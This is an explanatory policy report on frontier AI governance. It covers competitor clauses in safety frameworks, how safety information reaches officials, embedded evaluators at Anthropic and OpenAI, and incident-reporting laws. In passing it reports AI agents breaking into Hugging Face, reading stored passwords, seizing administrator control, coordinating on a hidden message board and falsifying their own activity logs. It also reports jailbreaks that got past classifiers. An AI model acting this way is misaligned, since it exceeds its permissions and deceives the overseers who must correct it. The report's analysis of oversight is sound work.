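The reasoning behind competitor clauses is easiest to see with two companies. Suppose Heron's only rival is Kestrel, a model from another invented company. Each model receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month, and its filter blocks 99% of them. Stricter filters annoy paying customers, so both companies would like to relax theirs.

Kestrel's maker moves first, adopting a cheaper filter that blocks 98%. Heron's maker then reasons that anyone Heron refuses can ask Kestrel instead, so its own strict filter protects hardly anyone. It reduces its filter's block rate to 97%, and Kestrel's maker makes the same argument about Heron.

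| Step | Heron blocks | Kestrel blocks | Dangerous requests answered each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 99% | 20 |
| Kestrel's maker saves money | 99% | 98% | 30 |
| Heron's maker cites Kestrel | 97% | 98% | 50 |
| Kestrel's maker cites Heron | 97% | 96% | 70 |
| Heron's maker cites Kestrel | 95% | 96% | 90 |

With each step, a company answers at most 20 more of the 2,000 requests, so it can truthfully call its own contribution small. Together, the companies now answer four and a half times as many dangerous requests as before.

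OpenAI's fourth condition would stop this if both companies followed it and knew how much the other's model blocked. Heron's maker would have to stay above Kestrel's 98%, so it might choose 98.5%. Kestrel's maker could not then go lower, because it was already below Heron. But if Heron's maker wrongly believed that Kestrel blocked only 96%, it could drop to 97% and think it had followed the rule. Kestrel's maker could then make the same mistake about Heron.

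Such mistakes are likely, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in London. Companies keep some safeguards secret and struggle to assess even their own models. They also have a motive to judge their own protections more favorably than a competitor's. At least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to competitors' models.

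Anthropic broadened the conditions under which it could loosen its restrictions. Its 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. By October 2024, the policy required only that a competitor have weaker safeguards and that there be a serious risk to the world. Google DeepMind moved partly the other way. In February 2025 it said that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September.

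Williams and colleagues also question whether the argument works when a company has its facts right. For misuse, it works only if criminals know which model is the least protected, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. A criminal who has only heard of Heron, for example, will use Heron even if another model is less protected. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model, so a second such model adds to the harm.

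The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, and a second has the same independent chance, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The second company has almost doubled the danger, and it can't excuse itself by pointing to the first.

Of these companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have defended the practice in detail. Anthropic argued in its earlier policy that it would add little to the risk. OpenAI argued that a careless competitor limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive, and that it is usually sensible to compare a model with what people could do without it, but they object to using a competitor as the standard. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

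Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released four months later, addresses part of this criticism. The company must now describe what it knows about competitors' safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. These requirements make a bad comparison easier to spot, but Anthropic still has little information to base it on.

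### Profit and the pauses of 2026

Some critics predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies as soon as the policies became inconvenient. They argued that a company needs enormous sums for computing power to stay at the frontier, and that investors and cloud companies will not provide this funding if they expect the company to withhold products for the public good. In their view, even a company founded on concern for safety must therefore behave as if profit came first, and its safety policy lasts only as long as its leaders want it to, since nobody outside can enforce it. The critics concluded that the public should pay less attention to these policies and more to legislation.

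OpenAI's decisions in 2026 do not fit the strongest form of this argument. The company paused training twice, gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and accepted expensive new monitoring. A company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue might have done some of this, but probably not all of it.

A more modest form of the critics' argument holds up better. They predicted that companies would drop their most expensive promises first, and so far they have been right. OpenAI's pauses were short, and the company had business reasons for them. Its agents had attacked another company and read its own stored passwords, and customers don't want a supplier that cannot control its products. Anthropic dropped a commitment under which a pause could have lasted for years while competitors took its customers. Profit may not have been Anthropic's motive, since the staff who defended the change gave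 reasons that would also apply to a nonprofit.

The critics noted that Meta had published no safety policy and had not suffered for it, but Meta published one in February 2025. Since 2024, some governments have also gained the power to penalise a company that breaks its own published rules, so it is no longer entirely true that nobody outside the company can enforce them.

### Calls for shared limits

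If each company's safeguards depend on its competitors', the obvious remedy is a limit that applies to all of them. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their rules so that developers do not move towards the weakest. Google DeepMind has written that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. In September 2026 Sam Altman joined others in calling for slower development.

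A shared limit would have stopped Heron and Kestrel. If both had to block at least 98% of dangerous requests, together they would answer at most 40 a month, whatever each believed about the other. But someone would have to test both filters, and neither company could test its competitor's.

Calls for the whole industry to slow down are also convenient for the companies that make them. An executive who makes one looks responsible and does not have to slow down until everyone else agrees. The call may still be sincere, because a company that feared losing a race would make the same one. A company would show that it meant it by supporting a specific binding rule that would delay its own next model.

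### What a published framework commits a company to

Officials generally understand that safety frameworks change. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Companies have encouraged the belief that their safety rules are fixed, using words such as "commitment" for rules they could revise. Journalists can also miss a revision. In August 2026, Help Net Security still listed harmful persuasion among the dangers that OpenAI's framework covers, although OpenAI had moved it to its terms of service sixteen months earlier.

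Legislators are more likely to make mistakes by reading the wrong document. Where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic addresses them in separate compliance documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and it explains how it meets its legal duties in its Frontier Governance Framework. A company could therefore weaken its widely discussed safety policy without changing the one that a state can enforce.

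A framework still constrains a company somewhat between revisions. Anthropic staff who want to loosen a filter know they will have to explain the change in the next public report, which discourages careless changes. But Senate Bill 53 penalises a developer only for breaking the rules in force at the time. A company that expected to break a rule could change it first, and would then have to publish an explanation within 30 days.

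## How officials learn about these decisions

A state lawyer checking whether a company followed its safety framework needs to know what happened inside the company, as does a senator deciding how to vote on a bill. Most of what reaches them first passes through several of the company's offices, and the people in each leave something out, usually for a sensible reason.

### From a research team to a senator

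Suppose researchers give Heron jobs in a simulated office. In 12 of 400 runs, it uses a password nobody has allowed it to use, and 9 of those 12 runs involved a deadline. One researcher blames a scoring rule that rewarded speed. Another disagrees, and the testing period ends before they can settle it.

| Who has the information | What they pass on or remember | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The full result and their disagreement about its cause | Nothing yet |
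| Safety staff | "Unauthorised password use in 3% of runs; monitoring reduces the risk" | The deadlines, the suspected cause and the disagreement |
| Lawyers | "Rare cases of unexpected access during testing" | The rate and the passwords |
| Policy and lobbying staff | "Our tests found rare problems, and we added safeguards" | What Heron did |
| The senator's aide, after a half-hour briefing on six subjects | "They found some problems in testing" | Any chance to question the researchers |
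| The senator | "They test their models and fix what they find" | Any sign that the cause is unknown |

Nobody at the company has lied. The senator has little use for the number of runs, but would probably want to know that the company can't explain Heron's behaviour. The safety staff removed that fact before any lawyer or lobbyist saw the result.

Real companies lose information in similar places. Nobody had told the OpenAI leaders handling the July break-in about the agents' message board, so OpenAI's lobbyists could hardly have told Congress about it.

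A company can also give officials an interpretation that it later withdraws. After Claude models had broken into other people's systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a "misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A legislator who read only the letter would have learned that somebody had set up a test badly, and might have asked nothing further.

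Officials who read a company's disclosures carefully can still be wrong, because the disclosures come out in stages. On 6 August 2026, Rep. Lieu's office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, which cited recent disclosures and described OpenAI's models roaming the internet unchecked for four days. The office had probably read those disclosures correctly, but OpenAI's later technical report dated the agents' first unauthorised internet access to May.

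### Three kinds of "policy" at OpenAI

At least three groups at OpenAI do work that people call policy, so an official could easily meet someone from one group and expect them to know what another group knows.

The product policy team advises the people building products and writes the rules for what users may do. In Lawfare's *Values in AI*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Brian Fuller of that team described how the company reviews a new product. Product staff bring a sketch of it, colleagues from across the company list what could go wrong, and they agree on safeguards and test them. Fuller went to law school and suggested that he would be little help with code. He also follows political news closely because regulation affects the company's strategy.

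Fuller said he had "never seen this process not work as it's supposed to". Three months earlier, OpenAI had launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Fuller may have been thinking only of his team's product reviews, not model updates, but a legislator would need to know the difference to understand his answer.

OpenAI's Global Affairs staff, led by longtime political operative Chris Lehane, argue for the company's positions to officials and the public. Lehane told Axios, in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, that OpenAI was promoting its economic proposals mainly in the states, where they had a better chance.

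OpenAI added a policy research team called Strategic Futures in 2026. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described the team in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview from about June. It was to look six to twelve months ahead, work closely with technical staff and help senior leaders shape policy on frontier AI. Ball expected companies to make their most important decisions, such as those on internal deployment, before releasing a model, when laws that apply only at release would not cover them.

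Ball's team, Strategic Futures, should know a good deal about what is coming, but its job is to advise OpenAI's leaders. Lehane's team, Global Affairs, talks to officials, but it presumably learns about technical decisions second-hand and has a position to defend. An official who wants to know what OpenAI will decide next spring would do better to talk to Strategic Futures, but is more likely to get a meeting with Global Affairs. Ball kept the right to write publicly about AI policy, and OpenAI did not review the interview before it came out, so some of what Ball learns may reach officials through public writing and interviews.

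Officials can find it hard to tell who is speaking for a company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna have supported Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns on AI. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that they did so in a personal capacity, that it had given no money to such groups and that no outside group spoke for it. That may be accurate, but employees have said Brockman makes many of the company's day-to-day security decisions, and a politician facing a campaign he helps to fund will find it hard to separate his political activity from OpenAI's.

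Lobbying staff can also draft legislation. After a draft bill leaked, thezvi reported that Anthropic, whose public policy team is led by former White House official Sarah Heck, had shared it with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. A busy aide may welcome a finished draft from people who understand the technology, but the draft also reflects the company's view of which decisions the law should not regulate.

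### What officials can learn elsewhere

*System cards* give officials the most technical detail. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra included evidence against releasing the model, which a lobbyist would have left out of a briefing. However, the cards are long, come out after the company has decided, and rarely identify who objected. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, for example, doesn't describe how the argument over releasing the model went.

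*Hearings* allow follow-up questions, if the right person is there to answer them. In June 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The witnesses included Sandra Joyce of Google, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the head of a security start-up and a policy analyst (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Joyce described her team's job as tracking hackers and disrupting their attacks (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*), so she was a good witness on cybersecurity but not the right person to ask who at Google approves a model. Meserole appeared for an industry body, which is even further from any one company's decisions (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

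Outside experts also brief Congress. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had planned a private briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* put its length at one hour, in which the three speakers were to cover AI risk as a whole.

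*Written questions* can be more precise. Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP. Senator Richard Blumenthal had sent a separate letter with an earlier deadline, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Both wrote after OpenAI had published its own investigation, which gave them something to ask about. A senator would have had no reason to ask whether agents had used an internal message board for weeks if no one had disclosed it.

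*Securities filings* are the best source on money, contracts and voting power. They can also include safety news, as Anthropic's did in November when the company met its threshold for faster research. But they are written for investors, and the law does not require a company to disclose in them which employee argued against a launch. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so officials depend more on the press for information about its finances.

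*Whistleblowers and the press* reveal arguments that companies leave out of their own accounts. The public knows that two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring because somebody showed their emails to a reporter. Such disclosures are irregular and can harm the people who make them. Officials usually cannot question an anonymous source.

Officials can learn more through a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is so far an allegation, but the state's lawyers may be able to use the case to obtain documents that OpenAI would not have volunteered.

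*Government testers* seem to tell the public less than they used to. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published results for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks and that jailbreaks got it to give answers it should have refused. The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and turned them into an attack that worked about half the time.

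A 2026 executive order set up a different arrangement, in which companies may volunteer a model for 30 days of testing before release. Intelligence agencies, in practice mainly the National Security Agency, are in charge, and the details are classified. Ball objected that officials could test models the public has never heard of against standards that nobody may disclose. He also thought a small circle of officials with little background in AI would make brittle decisions. Ball had an interest in the matter, since he was about to join a company that the programme would test, but he is right about the flow of information. A few intelligence officials may learn more than before under the programme, but most legislators and their aides learn nothing from it.

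None of these channels lets an official investigate an incident independently. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do so, and that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face attack had OpenAI's consent.

### METR inside Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has ongoing access inside a developer, similar to that of its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

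Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic can make exceptions for architecture if it sees a strong enough reason.

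METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report that covers chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. An official who has heard that Anthropic "cannot veto" what its evaluators publish could therefore wrongly assume that this applies to SecureBio.

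Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't choose a different one, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations, as NDTV reported. In August, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need access, which a company could refuse to renew.

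So far METR has not acted as if it feared losing access. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages left out of the public version of Anthropic's February Risk Report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It still criticised the report, and at the time it expected Anthropic to change the public version.

### What Anthropic removed from the November report

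METR's report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models came out three weeks after the announcement about embedded evaluators, but it followed different terms. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, that the work was separate and had begun earlier. Under this earlier agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

METR saw a great deal. According to thezvi, who quoted the report at length, it had:

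- scores and sample tasks for internal models
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained models over time
- figures for computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
- forecasts for a future model
- about 15 interviews, on topics fixed in advance that left out the most sensitive ones.

In a few cases Anthropic judged a piece of information too sensitive even for METR.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. It also removed METR's detailed description of the data, so readers got a summary of that too. The remaining material still gave the public new information, such as the results for the three unreleased models.

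METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain which findings depended on them. In a statement reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should for a question this important.

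METR said it saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but also that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in. An official who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue can read both statements but cannot see the information that changed METR's view.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: the material was commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because helping other developers go faster would worsen the danger METR was studying. But it would not prevent Anthropic from showing the full report to a few officials in confidence.

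Redactions don't always matter this much. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted. An official reading a report that a company has redacted should look for a statement like this before deciding how much to trust the report.

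### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it calls embedded assessors. It linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may talk to |
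| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | One run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

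A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a test in August, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Asking for confirmation is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken, but relying on the company under assessment to provide it is a weakness.

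If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before Apollo and the engineer have a substantive conversation, so OpenAI would know who had come forward. The NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

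These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, described watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them over information shared during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

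Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a company should not have the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms of the assessment support the article's criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

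Even so, the new agreements give outsiders more time than they had in the summer. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

Companies also have a good reason to limit access, since every outsider with a login is another way for secrets to leak. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had not accessed anything sensitive.

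None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi pointed out. For a regulator, this is the biggest gap, because a state enforcing a company's published framework most needs to know whether the company follows it. The closest is a second assessment, which Transluce hopes to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

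### How well do policymakers understand?

People in AI often complain that policymakers don't understand the companies, but the evidence for this is thin and mostly indirect.

Bills are one kind of evidence about what policymakers believe. Most of the laws and bills that seem to assume a simple picture of AI development also allow for a more complicated one. The clearest exception is the definition of deployment in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, though that may be a drafting mistake rather than a mistaken belief.

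*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the assumptions behind policy proposals more systematically. It covered five American proposals, one each from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, academic researchers, the California legislature and members of Congress. For each, the CSET team asked why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how, then worked out what would have to be true for the proposal to succeed.

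Most of the proposals depended on having enough people with AI skills and on workable processes and frameworks for managing AI. They differed on which techniques best reduce risk. These findings are useful for comparing proposals but provide little evidence of what officials know. An "assumption" in the study is a condition that a proposal needs, and it may well be true. Only two of the five proposals came from legislators, and the researchers warned that none of the five represents its sector. The researchers also left out when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which measures should apply.

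Ball, the main drafter of a national AI plan, said officials gave about 90 minutes' notice before imposing export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable. He thought the controls came from a mixture of real security concerns, politics and a lack of background in frontier AI. He also said he was joining OpenAI partly because he could not do his best work on frontier policy without information that only the companies have. If Ball felt that way, an aide who also handles farming and transport can't be expected to know much more. But he was explaining why he had taken a job at OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge of what outsiders can learn.

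McCandlish's admission that policymakers struggle to see how fast AI is advancing supports a more modest claim, that officials lack information. A legislator who does not know who approves a launch needs a different remedy from one who is wrongly certain that a safety committee must approve it. The evidence that officials are uninformed is much stronger than the evidence that they have misunderstood.

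Neither the CSET study nor Ball's interview measured what officials believe. To do that, researchers could ask a sample of legislators and their aides factual questions, such as whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can block a release, and count "don't know" separately from wrong answers. They would also need to ask company employees the same questions, because quite a few engineers might get them wrong too.

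### What companies misunderstand, and what they withhold

Officials also complain that AI executives misread government. Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic bringing sweeping plans to a Congress that has struggled for years to pass laws on privacy and social media. OpenAI's proposals included tax reform and a four-day working week. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Axios that "both coasts think that they're in charge".

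Axios suspected that some of these plans were partly calculated. A company can propose something that Congress will never pass and later say it warned everyone. Lehane's turn towards the states suggests that OpenAI, at least, knows how slowly Congress moves.

Some of the confusion also comes from what companies choose not to tell officials. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) pointed out that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Before a large training run, a company already has expected start and end dates, an estimate of the computing power, a prediction of the model's capabilities and a plan for testing it. Sharing these with a government would cost very little compared with the run.

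Companies resist disclosing dates and figures because competitors could use them to work out the companies' costs and release plans. That is a good argument against publishing the information, but a weaker one against telling a government in confidence. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to share more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each company.

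This pattern of disclosure helps explain why simple views of the companies persist. The system card, press coverage and briefings all tend to arrive around a launch, so the launch looks like the moment of decision. Companies have encouraged this impression. In the CSET researchers' summary, OpenAI's 2023 proposal used the company's governance structure to decide on deployment rather than to make earlier decisions about training.

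That proposal also gave important roles to OpenAI's Superalignment team and to a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. An aide who studied it carefully in 2023 would have understood the company well, but that knowledge was partly out of date within months. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and nobody had a duty to tell the aide about the change.

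## What regulators can do differently

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require frontier developers to tell officials about some of these decisions. Their rules rely mainly on disclosure, and the company still makes the first judgement about whether a model is safe enough to train, use or sell.

### Four sets of rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The final text of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The act takes effect on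 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies must start reporting to the state in January 2027 but have until January 2028 to meet the duties on frameworks and audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

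The European threshold is lower than the American one. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Heron's pre-training alone took nine times that many, which is slightly below the American threshold. A company can show that it meets the Act's duties by signing the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and more detailed than the Act.

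| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training | No separate filing | Company must file a disclosure statement before developing a model in the state | Only through the framework | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of knowing a model will reach the threshold |
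| Internal deployment | Confidential summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Regular summaries to the state | Described in the model report, if the model counts as on the market |
| Release | Public report by the day of release | The same | Public report before release | Model report to the EU's AI Office |
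| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | The same | Yearly update | Sent to the AI Office |
| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

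The Illinois entries on reporting are based on the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

California makes more information public than Europe does, because European rules send similar disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Internal models are an exception, because although California's legislators first planned to make companies publish their assessments of internal use, late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

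The same amendments cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York later made similar cuts, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These fines are small for the largest developers: OpenAI took in $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In Europe, a company with $40 billion in annual sales could face a fine of $1.2 billion. Under Article 93, the European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. The California and New York laws don't give the states this power over unsafe models.

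The American laws may not survive in their present form. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes California and New York as likely targets.

### What counts as an incident

California's legislators declared in SB 53's opening findings that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. This assumes that companies will have to report a problem while officials can still respond. The law's own definitions make that unlikely in many cases.

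Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm: death or injury from the theft of a model's parameters, death or injury from a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

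The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents falsified their own activity logs, and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased. If the attack counted and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to tell California. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made it disclose the attack sooner.

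New York's deadline could have started earlier, though. The 72 hours begin once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by putting off a conclusion. By 5 July OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and a New York official could have argued that this knowledge was enough to start the 72 hours.

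Neither law would cover, under any interpretation, the first note an agent left for other agents in May. Officials who want warnings that early would have to ask companies to report near misses as well, and would then receive many reports of events that turn out to be insignificant.

### Government testing before release

CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with the companies, so its access depends on what they offer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the testers found several ways past these filters, including jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

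If the testers think a model should wait, they can tell the company and other officials, but a voluntary agreement gives them no power to stop the launch. The intelligence agencies can't stop a launch through their 30-day reviews either.

The export controls on Claude Fable and the delay to GPT-5.6 showed that the government has other ways to apply pressure. A company may therefore treat a tester's advice as an order. That could improve safety, but it also lets officials delay a product without publishing a reason or giving the company a way to appeal.

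The government has good reason to keep attack methods secret in its classified reviews, but less reason to hide how many models it reviewed, how many companies made changes afterwards and whether any launched against advice. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that is friendly with the White House gets an easier review than one that has quarrelled with it.

Two bills in Congress would go further. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency authority over AI, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. To use it, either official would have to learn of an emergency in time, and in 2026 even OpenAI's own leaders failed to do so.

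### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should apply to companies based on what they spend, regardless of which models they have. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They give three reasons. Training compute has become a poor guide to ability, because a small model can do very well if it is given more computing time to produce an answer or runs alongside many copies of itself. A law that applied only to models with dangerous traits would be worse than one based on training compute, since a company could avoid it by not testing for those traits. Some risks also don't come from any particular model. For example, a developer might fail to protect a research secret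 or quietly disband a committee meant to challenge its decisions.

Under this proposal, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially raise the risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to decide whether the company had released a "new" model, changed an old one or connected two together. This suits how developers work, with many checkpoints and constant small changes.

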